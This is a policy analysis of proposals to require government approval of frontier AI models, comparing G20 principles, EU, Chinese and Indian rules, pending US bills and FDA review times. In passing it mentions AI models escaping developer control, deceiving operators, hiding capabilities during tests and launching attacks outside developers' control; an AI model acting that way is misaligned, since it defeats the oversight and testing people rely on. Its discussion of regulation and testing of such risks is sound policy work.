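The disagreement is mostly about III.2, specifically whether existing law deals "adequately" with a model that can attack networks. If fines, lawsuits and prosecutions after an attack are good enough, the law duplicates existing protections. If one release could lead to thousands of break-ins before a court hears the first case, there is a gap, and the clause doesn't limit the kind of rule a government may use to fill it. The law's supporters could cite the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and advises the G20. Stan reports that, in the week of the meeting, the chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial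 stability.

The supporters have the stronger argument for a law this narrow, since it names a new danger, leaves ordinary uses to existing regulators and limits the delay. A broader law would be much harder to defend. A government that required a permit for every AI product, from spam filters to satellite navigation, would be ignoring sector regulators that already do the work and delaying products that pose little danger. That law would go against III.1, III.2 and III.6, though the government would face at most criticism. The Principles therefore affect how a government designs and justifies an approval rule more than whether it may have one.

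### The EU's checks before sale

Several of the governments at Chapel Hill already had rules that apply before release, and endorsing the Principles did not require them to repeal those rules. Stan wrote that Europe had "already built what the US is arguing against". This is true of new rules and oversight bodies, but only partly true of approval.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest pre-sale duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, including sorting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, marking exams and helping police to assess evidence. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight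 and show that it is accurate and secure enough. The provider must then complete a "conformity assessment", which checks the system against those requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark found on European toys and appliances. For most of the listed uses, it must also register the system in an EU database.

Whether this counts as approval depends on who does the assessment. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system without outside approval. But products that already needed outside certification, including many medical devices, must satisfy a "notified body", an independent certifier designated by a national government. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need to as well. If the notified body refuses, the product can't go on the market. A notified body works more like the FAA than the FDA because it checks a product against set requirements.

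The Act scheduled most of these high-risk duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. A supporter of the Carolina Principles could call that an application of clause III.5.

Providers of general-purpose models, the kind Sacks was talking about, have different duties. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

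The EU requires providers to test frontier models but does not require them to get the European Commission's permission before release. An American company could therefore lawfully put a model on sale in Paris the day it finished its own tests. After release, the Commission can call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse.

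### China's filing before public release

China's rules come much closer to what Sacks condemned. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued interim measures on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically any popular chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Companies that develop models for research or internal use are exempt until they offer those models to the public.

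A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets. Assessors who check answers by hand draw at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

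In practice, "filing" means that a company waits for the regulator to accept its submission before opening a chatbot to the public, and officials can test the model and ask for changes. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, when the first group of companies received clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. A company that builds on a model with an accepted filing usually completes a simpler registration with local officials.

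China's filing rule amounts to approval, and political censorship is one of its main purposes. China could still endorse the Principles without embarrassment, because a Chinese official can describe the rule as sovereign policy for a novel consideration, and nothing in the text entitles anyone to disagree. Sacks had cited rivalry with China in June as a reason to avoid approval, but China was already making its own chatbot companies wait for officials.

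### India's two-week experiment

India briefly tried something similar. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was still being tested or otherwise unreliable, and to label such models as possibly unreliable. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

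Entrepreneurs and investors protested immediately. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, although the advisory made no such distinction. Lawyers doubted whether an advisory could create a legal duty. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission.

Opponents of approval can fairly cite India's permit system as a warning, since it shows how quickly a government can announce a permit requirement without deciding who needs a permit, who will judge the applications or by what standard. It is weaker evidence against a scheme that has settled those questions. India never ran the system long enough for anyone to learn how many models it would have delayed.

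### How governments read the result

*President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (Bolt, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump summed up the Principles as "SMART Rules and Standards, NOT more Regulation" and urged other countries to follow the American lead. "SMART Rules and Standards" is a fair description of clause III.4, which promotes standards that set a required result and let companies choose how to reach it. But "NOT more Regulation" leaves out clause III.2, which provides for new regulation where existing law is inadequate. Bolt, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, called the outcome "a policy of non-regulation" but said later in the article that the signatories had committed themselves to regulating specific issues.

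Lutnick and Kratsios were more careful in the official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Lutnick said the ministers' statement would give entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas", and Kratsios praised "flexible policy frameworks". The department summarised the Principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen the route to market and enable "trusted" adoption. It did not claim that anyone had agreed not to create new regulators, though the hosts would have had good reason to announce such an agreement.

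Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, evidently saw no conflict between the Principles and more testing, and did not treat the agreement as a change of course for Europe. She told Axios that she wanted the EU to make its rules simpler and faster for business. The EU's planned framework for testing models before release would also cover trusted partners' access to them, and she said the EU was discussing it with the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. After the meeting, she told Bloomberg that governments should prepare together for risks such as the recent run of attacks by AI models acting outside their developers' control.

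Canada had wanted "public trust and safety". The preamble includes public trust among the aims that governments repeatedly have to pursue, though this may or may not be because of Canada. The Principles refer to risk and security in several places but never use the word "safety".

### Adoption by the leaders

Bloomberg reported that after the ministers' endorsement, the Principles were to go to G20 leaders for formal adoption at their summit. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) gives the venue as Trump National Doral, a resort owned by the president's family, and the dates as 14 and 15 December 2026. *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that South Africa is not on the summit's guest list either, but Poland is.

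As of 5 December, the leaders had not adopted anything. Their senior negotiators, the sherpas, had been drafting a joint declaration for months. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that American negotiators wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", which left out AI. By early December the draft was well advanced. In RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026), the Russian diplomat Marat Berdyev said that disagreements remained in some sections, particularly on trade. He did not name AI as one of the disagreements. Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) says the sherpas' last attempt to resolve the disagreements would run from 10 to 12 December.

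A dispute over tariffs could still hold up a declaration whose wording on technology is uncontroversial. If the leaders agree, they may "endorse", "welcome" or "take note" of the Principles, which diplomats treat as descending degrees of support. In 2019 the leaders "welcomed" the G20's AI Principles and called them non-binding in the same sentence. A global agreement on AI may soon follow the Carolina Principles. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham intends to use the presidency to broker one.

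## What safety advocates propose: licences, required tests and powers to block

In autumn 2026 Congress had before it several bills that opponents might call an "FDA for AI". They relied mainly on tests, audits and emergency powers, and hardly any would have made developers wait for official approval of each model. The phrase better fits some proposals from 2023, when licensing was a popular idea in Washington, and the plans of a few researchers and advocates outside Congress.

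### Licensing proposals in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He also suggested audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, for example to show that it could not copy itself onto other computers. His plan combined licensing with something close to approval of each model. He later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

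Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors set out the academic case in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse, and that models spread quickly once published or stolen. They wanted safety standards, a register to show governments what companies were building, and a way to make companies comply. Licences for releasing frontier models, and perhaps for developing them, were the strongest option they discussed.

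In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in an outline for legislation. An independent body would oversee companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. Officials would license the company and check that it tested its models, but would not decide on each model. The outline was one page long and left deadlines and appeals for later.

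### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal dropped licensing in the bill they introduced in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Nobody could release a covered system without doing both. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

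The testers would estimate how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers escape from human control, use as a weapon by hostile states or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and deception of the system's operators. It also covers a significant erosion of "economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which would be very hard to predict from laboratory tests of a single model. The testers would attack the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers and give the developer a formal report.

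The bill requires testing but sets no safety criteria for a model to meet, and it gives the department no express power to refuse a release. A developer could take part, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported instead that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met the required safety criteria.

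The bill could still create the queue that Sacks warned about, because it doesn't limit how long the tests may take or define when a developer has participated enough to go ahead. A cautious company would probably wait for the final report, and the bill has no procedure for appealing a delay. A deadline of a few weeks would solve most of this.

The bill could also lead to an approval requirement later. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing and certification requirements, and update its advice every year until the programme expired after seven years. It would also have to prepare options, possibly including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals.

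### The FRONTIER Act

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its five original co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

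Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft combined reporting duties and compulsory audits for frontier developers with provisions on the workforce and on pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act still overrides state law, but only where states put new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports.

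The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model, including the results of its risk assessments, by the time of release, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. It must file a statement identifying its owners before it may develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives officials no power to turn a company down, so this requirement is a register rather than a licence.

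The heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The bill would have the Commerce Department license these organisations, but not the AI companies. The verifiers would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifiers would have another seven to judge whether that is enough.

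Under their standard, which resembles the FDA's, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped to make a weapon or evaded its developer's control. Nobody has a settled way to estimate those probabilities, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

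A bad report does not stop a release, but if the verifiers find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model. The Secretary can also act without a referral and against smaller frontier developers. An order can cover training and internal use as well as release.

The Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary must issue a final order with written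 findings before it lapses to keep the restriction in place. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Suppose a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and loses on day 40. On day 45 the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts until day 135. The developer could not go to court before the final order, except to raise constitutional claims, because the bill bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until then. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and the losing side could appeal. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

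Outside emergencies, the bill combines disclosure with compulsory audits. Its emergency power goes further, but a model could still go on sale unless the Commerce Secretary intervened, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The bill would also bar the President and all agencies from restricting a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### A power to shut models down

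Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a revenue threshold of $500 million a year and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

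The two accounts differ on when the government could step in. Lieu's office describes systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes a deployed model that causes it. Under the first reading, officials could shut down a model on its release day because of what it might do, so a company might seek informal clearance beforehand. The second reading is close to the after-the-fact regulation that Sacks prefers. Neither reading would require developers to ask permission. A shutdown order would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

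### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Outside evaluators would review each company's own assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could act if the company had skipped required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic left open how to keep the agency in check,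 but one option was to make it sue for these remedies in court.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model and to make the case itself. No other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department and warn it of an imminent risk within 72 hours.

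*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Hashim thought the draft handled company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

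Involving a judge guards against an official blocking a company's models to punish it for its politics. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that had been through something similar. But a judge who must weigh the technical evidence from scratch may need weeks, and a model that can break into power grids could cause harm before then. Anthropic's June framework contained a better compromise, which would let an agency impose temporary restrictions that would end unless a court upheld them. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

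### Proposals for approval of each model

Michael Posner, who directs the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School of Business, has proposed requiring frontier models to go through an FDA-style review before release. In Just Security, one of his colleagues proposed a narrower version that would require review for models that cross the government's classified threshold for cyber ability. Reviewers would assess whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The colleague noted that the White House economist Kevin Hassett had also made the comparison with drugs that spring. The article proposes no deadline for the reviewers and no route of appeal, both of which a bill would need.

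Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a much broader version. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which focus on dangers from advanced AI. Officials would control who may train a frontier model, offer access to one or publish its weights. A developer would have to make the case for a model's safety before starting to develop it. Part of the idea comes from nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it.

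Controlling training as well as release makes some sense if a model could escape or be stolen before it goes on sale. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so they would be judging a plan, much as FDA staff do when a company asks to start human trials.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who examines what | Power to stop a model | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and sensitive uses | An independent body checks the company's safety programmes | Refusing or withdrawing the company's licence | For the licence, but not for each model |
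| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests the model | None, if the developer takes part | Unclear, as the tests have no deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger firms | Licensed verifiers assess the largest firms' safeguards | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Revenue and computing thresholds | Homeland Security looks for catastrophic harm | Order to slow or shut down | No |
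| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent catastrophe from a listed cause | Registered evaluators check models | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | No |
| Just Security's cyber review | Classified threshold for cyber ability | Government tests whether the model can exploit flaws | Refusal of approval | Yes |
| Mark and Scher's approval scheme | Training or releasing a frontier model | A regulator examines the developer's safety case | Refusal at either stage | Yes |

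### Prospects after the November elections

None of the bills had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. That month Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on one of their AI bills, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

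Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a competing Senate bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. In October Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought a deal was a long way off. Their article, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee on energy and commerce, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

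All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks Democratic control makes strong AI legislation much more likely. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued on 1 December that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver it.

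Democrats still can't pass an FDA for AI alone. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation in September, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A bill with Republican sponsors and no approval requirement, like the FRONTIER Act, therefore has better prospects.

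### What approval needs in order to work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI badly. They identify four areas where the fit is weak.

One difficulty is defining the product, since a developer may change a model every few weeks. Reviewers could not keep up if every change needed approval, but an approval that never had to be renewed would soon apply to a model that nobody uses. The same problem arises under the FRONTIER Act, even though it only requires reports. The Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the release of the weights, and gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide what else counts.

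Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put meaningful probabilities on outcomes. Drug trials mostly avoid it. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction to a drug, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. AI testers can test whether a model is able to break into a network, but they have no comparable sample of catastrophes from which to estimate how often someone will use it to black out a city. A model may also hide its true capabilities during a test and might well pass as a result. The Risk Evaluation Act counts such concealment as an adverse incident.

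Harm from AI can also spread beyond its users. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, and they can weigh the risk against their own illness, whereas a cyberattack carried out with an AI model hurts people who gain nothing from the model. Drug companies limit the danger of early trials by starting with a few dozen volunteers, but giving a dangerous model to a few dozen people would not limit the damage in the same way.

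Their remaining concern is that many companies share the work of building and running AI products. A drug has one manufacturer that applies for approval and is responsible for the product. With AI, one firm may train the model, another run it on its servers, a third fine-tune it and a fourth sell an app built on it. A regulator would have to decide which of them must apply, and who is responsible if the danger comes from the combination of their work.

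These problems are smaller for a narrow cyber review, which has a fairly clear test, and much larger for a general judgment that a model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests, and the FDA developed its methods over decades. That favours starting with audits and compulsory testing, whatever one thinks of approval in the long run. Sacks could fairly reply that such rules might become a first step towards approval, and the Risk Evaluation Act openly provides for that possibility.

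### Is approval a restraint on speech?

American opponents also object on legal grounds. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. If publishing an AI model is speech, a ban on releasing one without approval could be a prior restraint.

In the best-known case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but US arms export rules required a licence. A federal district court agreed with him that the program's source code was speech. Mark and Scher point out that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine, and that the case left no binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but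 not the weights, because a list of billions of numbers communicates little to a human reader. It is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule.

Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive even if the First Amendment applies, because courts allow some administrative restraints that come with procedural safeguards. The main precedent for those safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. In 2002 the Supreme Court required only clear standards and effective court review for Chicago's permits for large events in parks, because the city issued them without regard to what people would say.

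A test of whether a model can break into computers resembles the park permits, because it doesn't depend on the views expressed in the model's output. A reviewer who checked a chatbot's political answers, as Chinese officials do, would face at least the stricter rules. Classifying AI research as secret would be even harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow it only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

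The bills would fare differently under the stricter rules. If courts treated the Risk Evaluation Act's testing duty as a restraint, its lack of a deadline and a standard would be a serious weakness. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and sets deadlines, but 45 days without access to a judge might be too long. Anthropic's draft should have the least trouble, because the government would have to win in court before it could block anything. The free-speech objection therefore gives lawmakers a reason to choose the arrangement that Hashim and Calvin consider too weak. Adding deadlines and faster court review to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would answer much of the objection and weaken safety less than requiring the government to win in court first.

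Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects officials with a veto to favour some companies and punish others. He considers the risk especially high for a product that can create expressive content. But he prefers a vetting system set up by Congress to informal pressure from the White House, because he thinks such a system would at least have technical criteria, published reasons and a way to appeal.

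### Which proposals the Chapel Hill argument reaches

Sacks's objections apply fully to Mark and Scher's scheme and to Posner's review. Both would delay finished models, which makes his arguments about speed, queues and the adequacy of existing law relevant. The narrow cyber version would affect far fewer models, and a deadline could keep the delays short. Altman's 2023 plan would have faced the same objections because it included pass-or-fail tests.

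The Blumenthal–Hawley outline is open mainly to the objection about founders, because it would license companies rather than approve each model. Sacks's argument applies to the Risk Evaluation Act only to the extent that the Act's tests delay releases.

His points about speed and queues do not apply to the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or Anthropic's draft, since a developer could release a model under any of them without waiting for an official to approve it. The premise about founders barely applies either, because two students in a garage do not spend $10 billion on AI and could not afford a training run large enough to trigger even the FRONTIER Act's lightest duties. Opponents of these bills have to argue that existing law is enough, or object separately to new regulators. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, though inside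 an existing department.

Sacks said governments could consider much of what the FRONTIER Act contains. The Act would require developers to disclose their risk assessments and pay for outside audits, and Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators. He might still object to the cost or the details, but not on the grounds he gave at Chapel Hill. The main disagreement is about what should happen when an audit finds an imminent danger and the developer wants to go ahead. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the developer, and Anthropic's draft would let a judge do so. Sacks's list of acceptable measures includes no such power, so the developer would decide.

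## Would approval be too slow for AI?

Sacks's first premise compares the years a medicine takes to get from its first tests to the end of official review with the two months between AI model releases. But a developer can start building a model long before it releases the previous one, so the two months don't measure how long a model takes to develop. Whether approval would be too slow depends mostly on how long officials need for each review and how many models they can review at once.

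### How long the FDA takes over a medicine

Trials take up most of the time. The FDA estimates that phase 1 lasts several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years. Officials can start reading the company's application only after the trials end.

The FDA has agreed to deadlines with the industry in return for fees. According to the FDA's *Priority Review*, the agency's goal is to decide within ten months on a standard application, and within six on a drug that would be a significant improvement for patients with a serious condition. If the drug has a new active ingredient, this period begins only after the agency's 60-day check that the application is complete, so its maker should expect to wait 12 months, or eight with priority.

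Actual waits are close to the goals. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* estimates that the median time from application to approval in fiscal year 2025 was 12 months for standard applications and eight months for priority ones. Among applications for new drugs and biological products filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency decided 38 of 40 priority cases and 27 of 29 standard cases on time, with four more standard cases still pending.

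Refusals add to the wait. So far, only 68% of that year's standard applications and 76% of its priority applications have won approval in the first round. A company whose application is refused can fix the problems and reapply, and the FDA then aims to decide within two or six months, depending on how much it has to review.

FDA review therefore takes up about one year of a process that often lasts six or more. The FDA points out that priority status shortens only the review, not the trials.

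Drug trials are slow because researchers have to recruit patients and then wait to see what happens to them. AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and finish in days, but some questions about AI also take people and time to answer. Researchers have to watch novices work in a laboratory to learn whether a model would help them grow a dangerous virus, and they would have to follow teenagers for months to learn whether a chatbot makes them lonelier. Approval would take years if a regulator required that kind of evidence before release, but not if it only required tests of whether a model can break into computer networks.

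AI approval would still need an official review, because somebody would have to read the developer's evidence, check it and decide. A year-long review would be too slow for a product that its maker replaces every few months. But drug reviewers spend part of their year on patient records and factory inspections, and an AI reviewer with one narrow question to answer would have much less to read.

### Do new models appear every two months?

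The claim that approval would be too slow for AI is roughly right. Anthropic made seven releases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, an average of 58 days apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Several companies compete at this level, so the gaps between releases across the industry are even shorter.

Not all of these releases would need a full review. One of Anthropic's seven was a small, cheap model, and another was a modest upgrade of a model eleven weeks old. Releases of Opus, then Anthropic's largest line, were 86 days apart on average. A rule limited to the most capable models would apply closer to once every three months, and a rule limited to models with new dangerous abilities would apply less often.

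### AI software that the FDA already clears

Medical software is the closest real case. A company can't sell a program that spots tumours on mammograms in the United States until the FDA clears it. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the agency's public list. Using an earlier version of the list, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found ten devices from the first ten years after 1995 and 253 from 2024.

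About 96% of the devices on that earlier list took the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. A maker changing its own cleared device can sometimes use a shorter version, the Special 510(k). A new kind of device with nothing to compare it to usually goes through the De Novo process, which creates a category that makers of later devices can cite.

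Clearance on the main route takes about five months. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 devices from 2024, about two-thirds of that year's devices on the later list. The consultancy Innolitics has newer counts in its *2025 Year in Review* and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

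| Period and source | AI devices | 510(k) median | De Novo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Almarie and colleagues | 168 | 151 days | 372 days (median) |
| 2025, Innolitics | 295 | 142 days | Not counted separately |
| April to June 2026, Innolitics | 86 | 170.5 days (traditional), 29 days (Special) | 328 and 485 days (two devices) |

The quickest case in 2024 took 23 days and the slowest took 887. The FDA's target for a 510(k) is 90 days, but 510k Database's *FDA 510(k) Review Time and Clearance Timeline* explains that the agency stops its clock while it waits for a maker to answer questions, so the calendar time is longer.

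The 29-day figure is the most relevant to Sacks's argument, because Special 510(k)s are for products that keep changing. In two of the 12 from that quarter, Lunit changed the model and outputs of its mammography software, and Aidoc moved its tool for reading scans of blood vessels in the head to a cloud system. Each company already had a cleared product, and officials had to judge only the change.

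Makers can avoid even that wait with a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they should have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without applying again.

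*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The retrained version had to meet the accuracy targets the FDA had accepted for the original. The developers tested it on patients whose scans they had not used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

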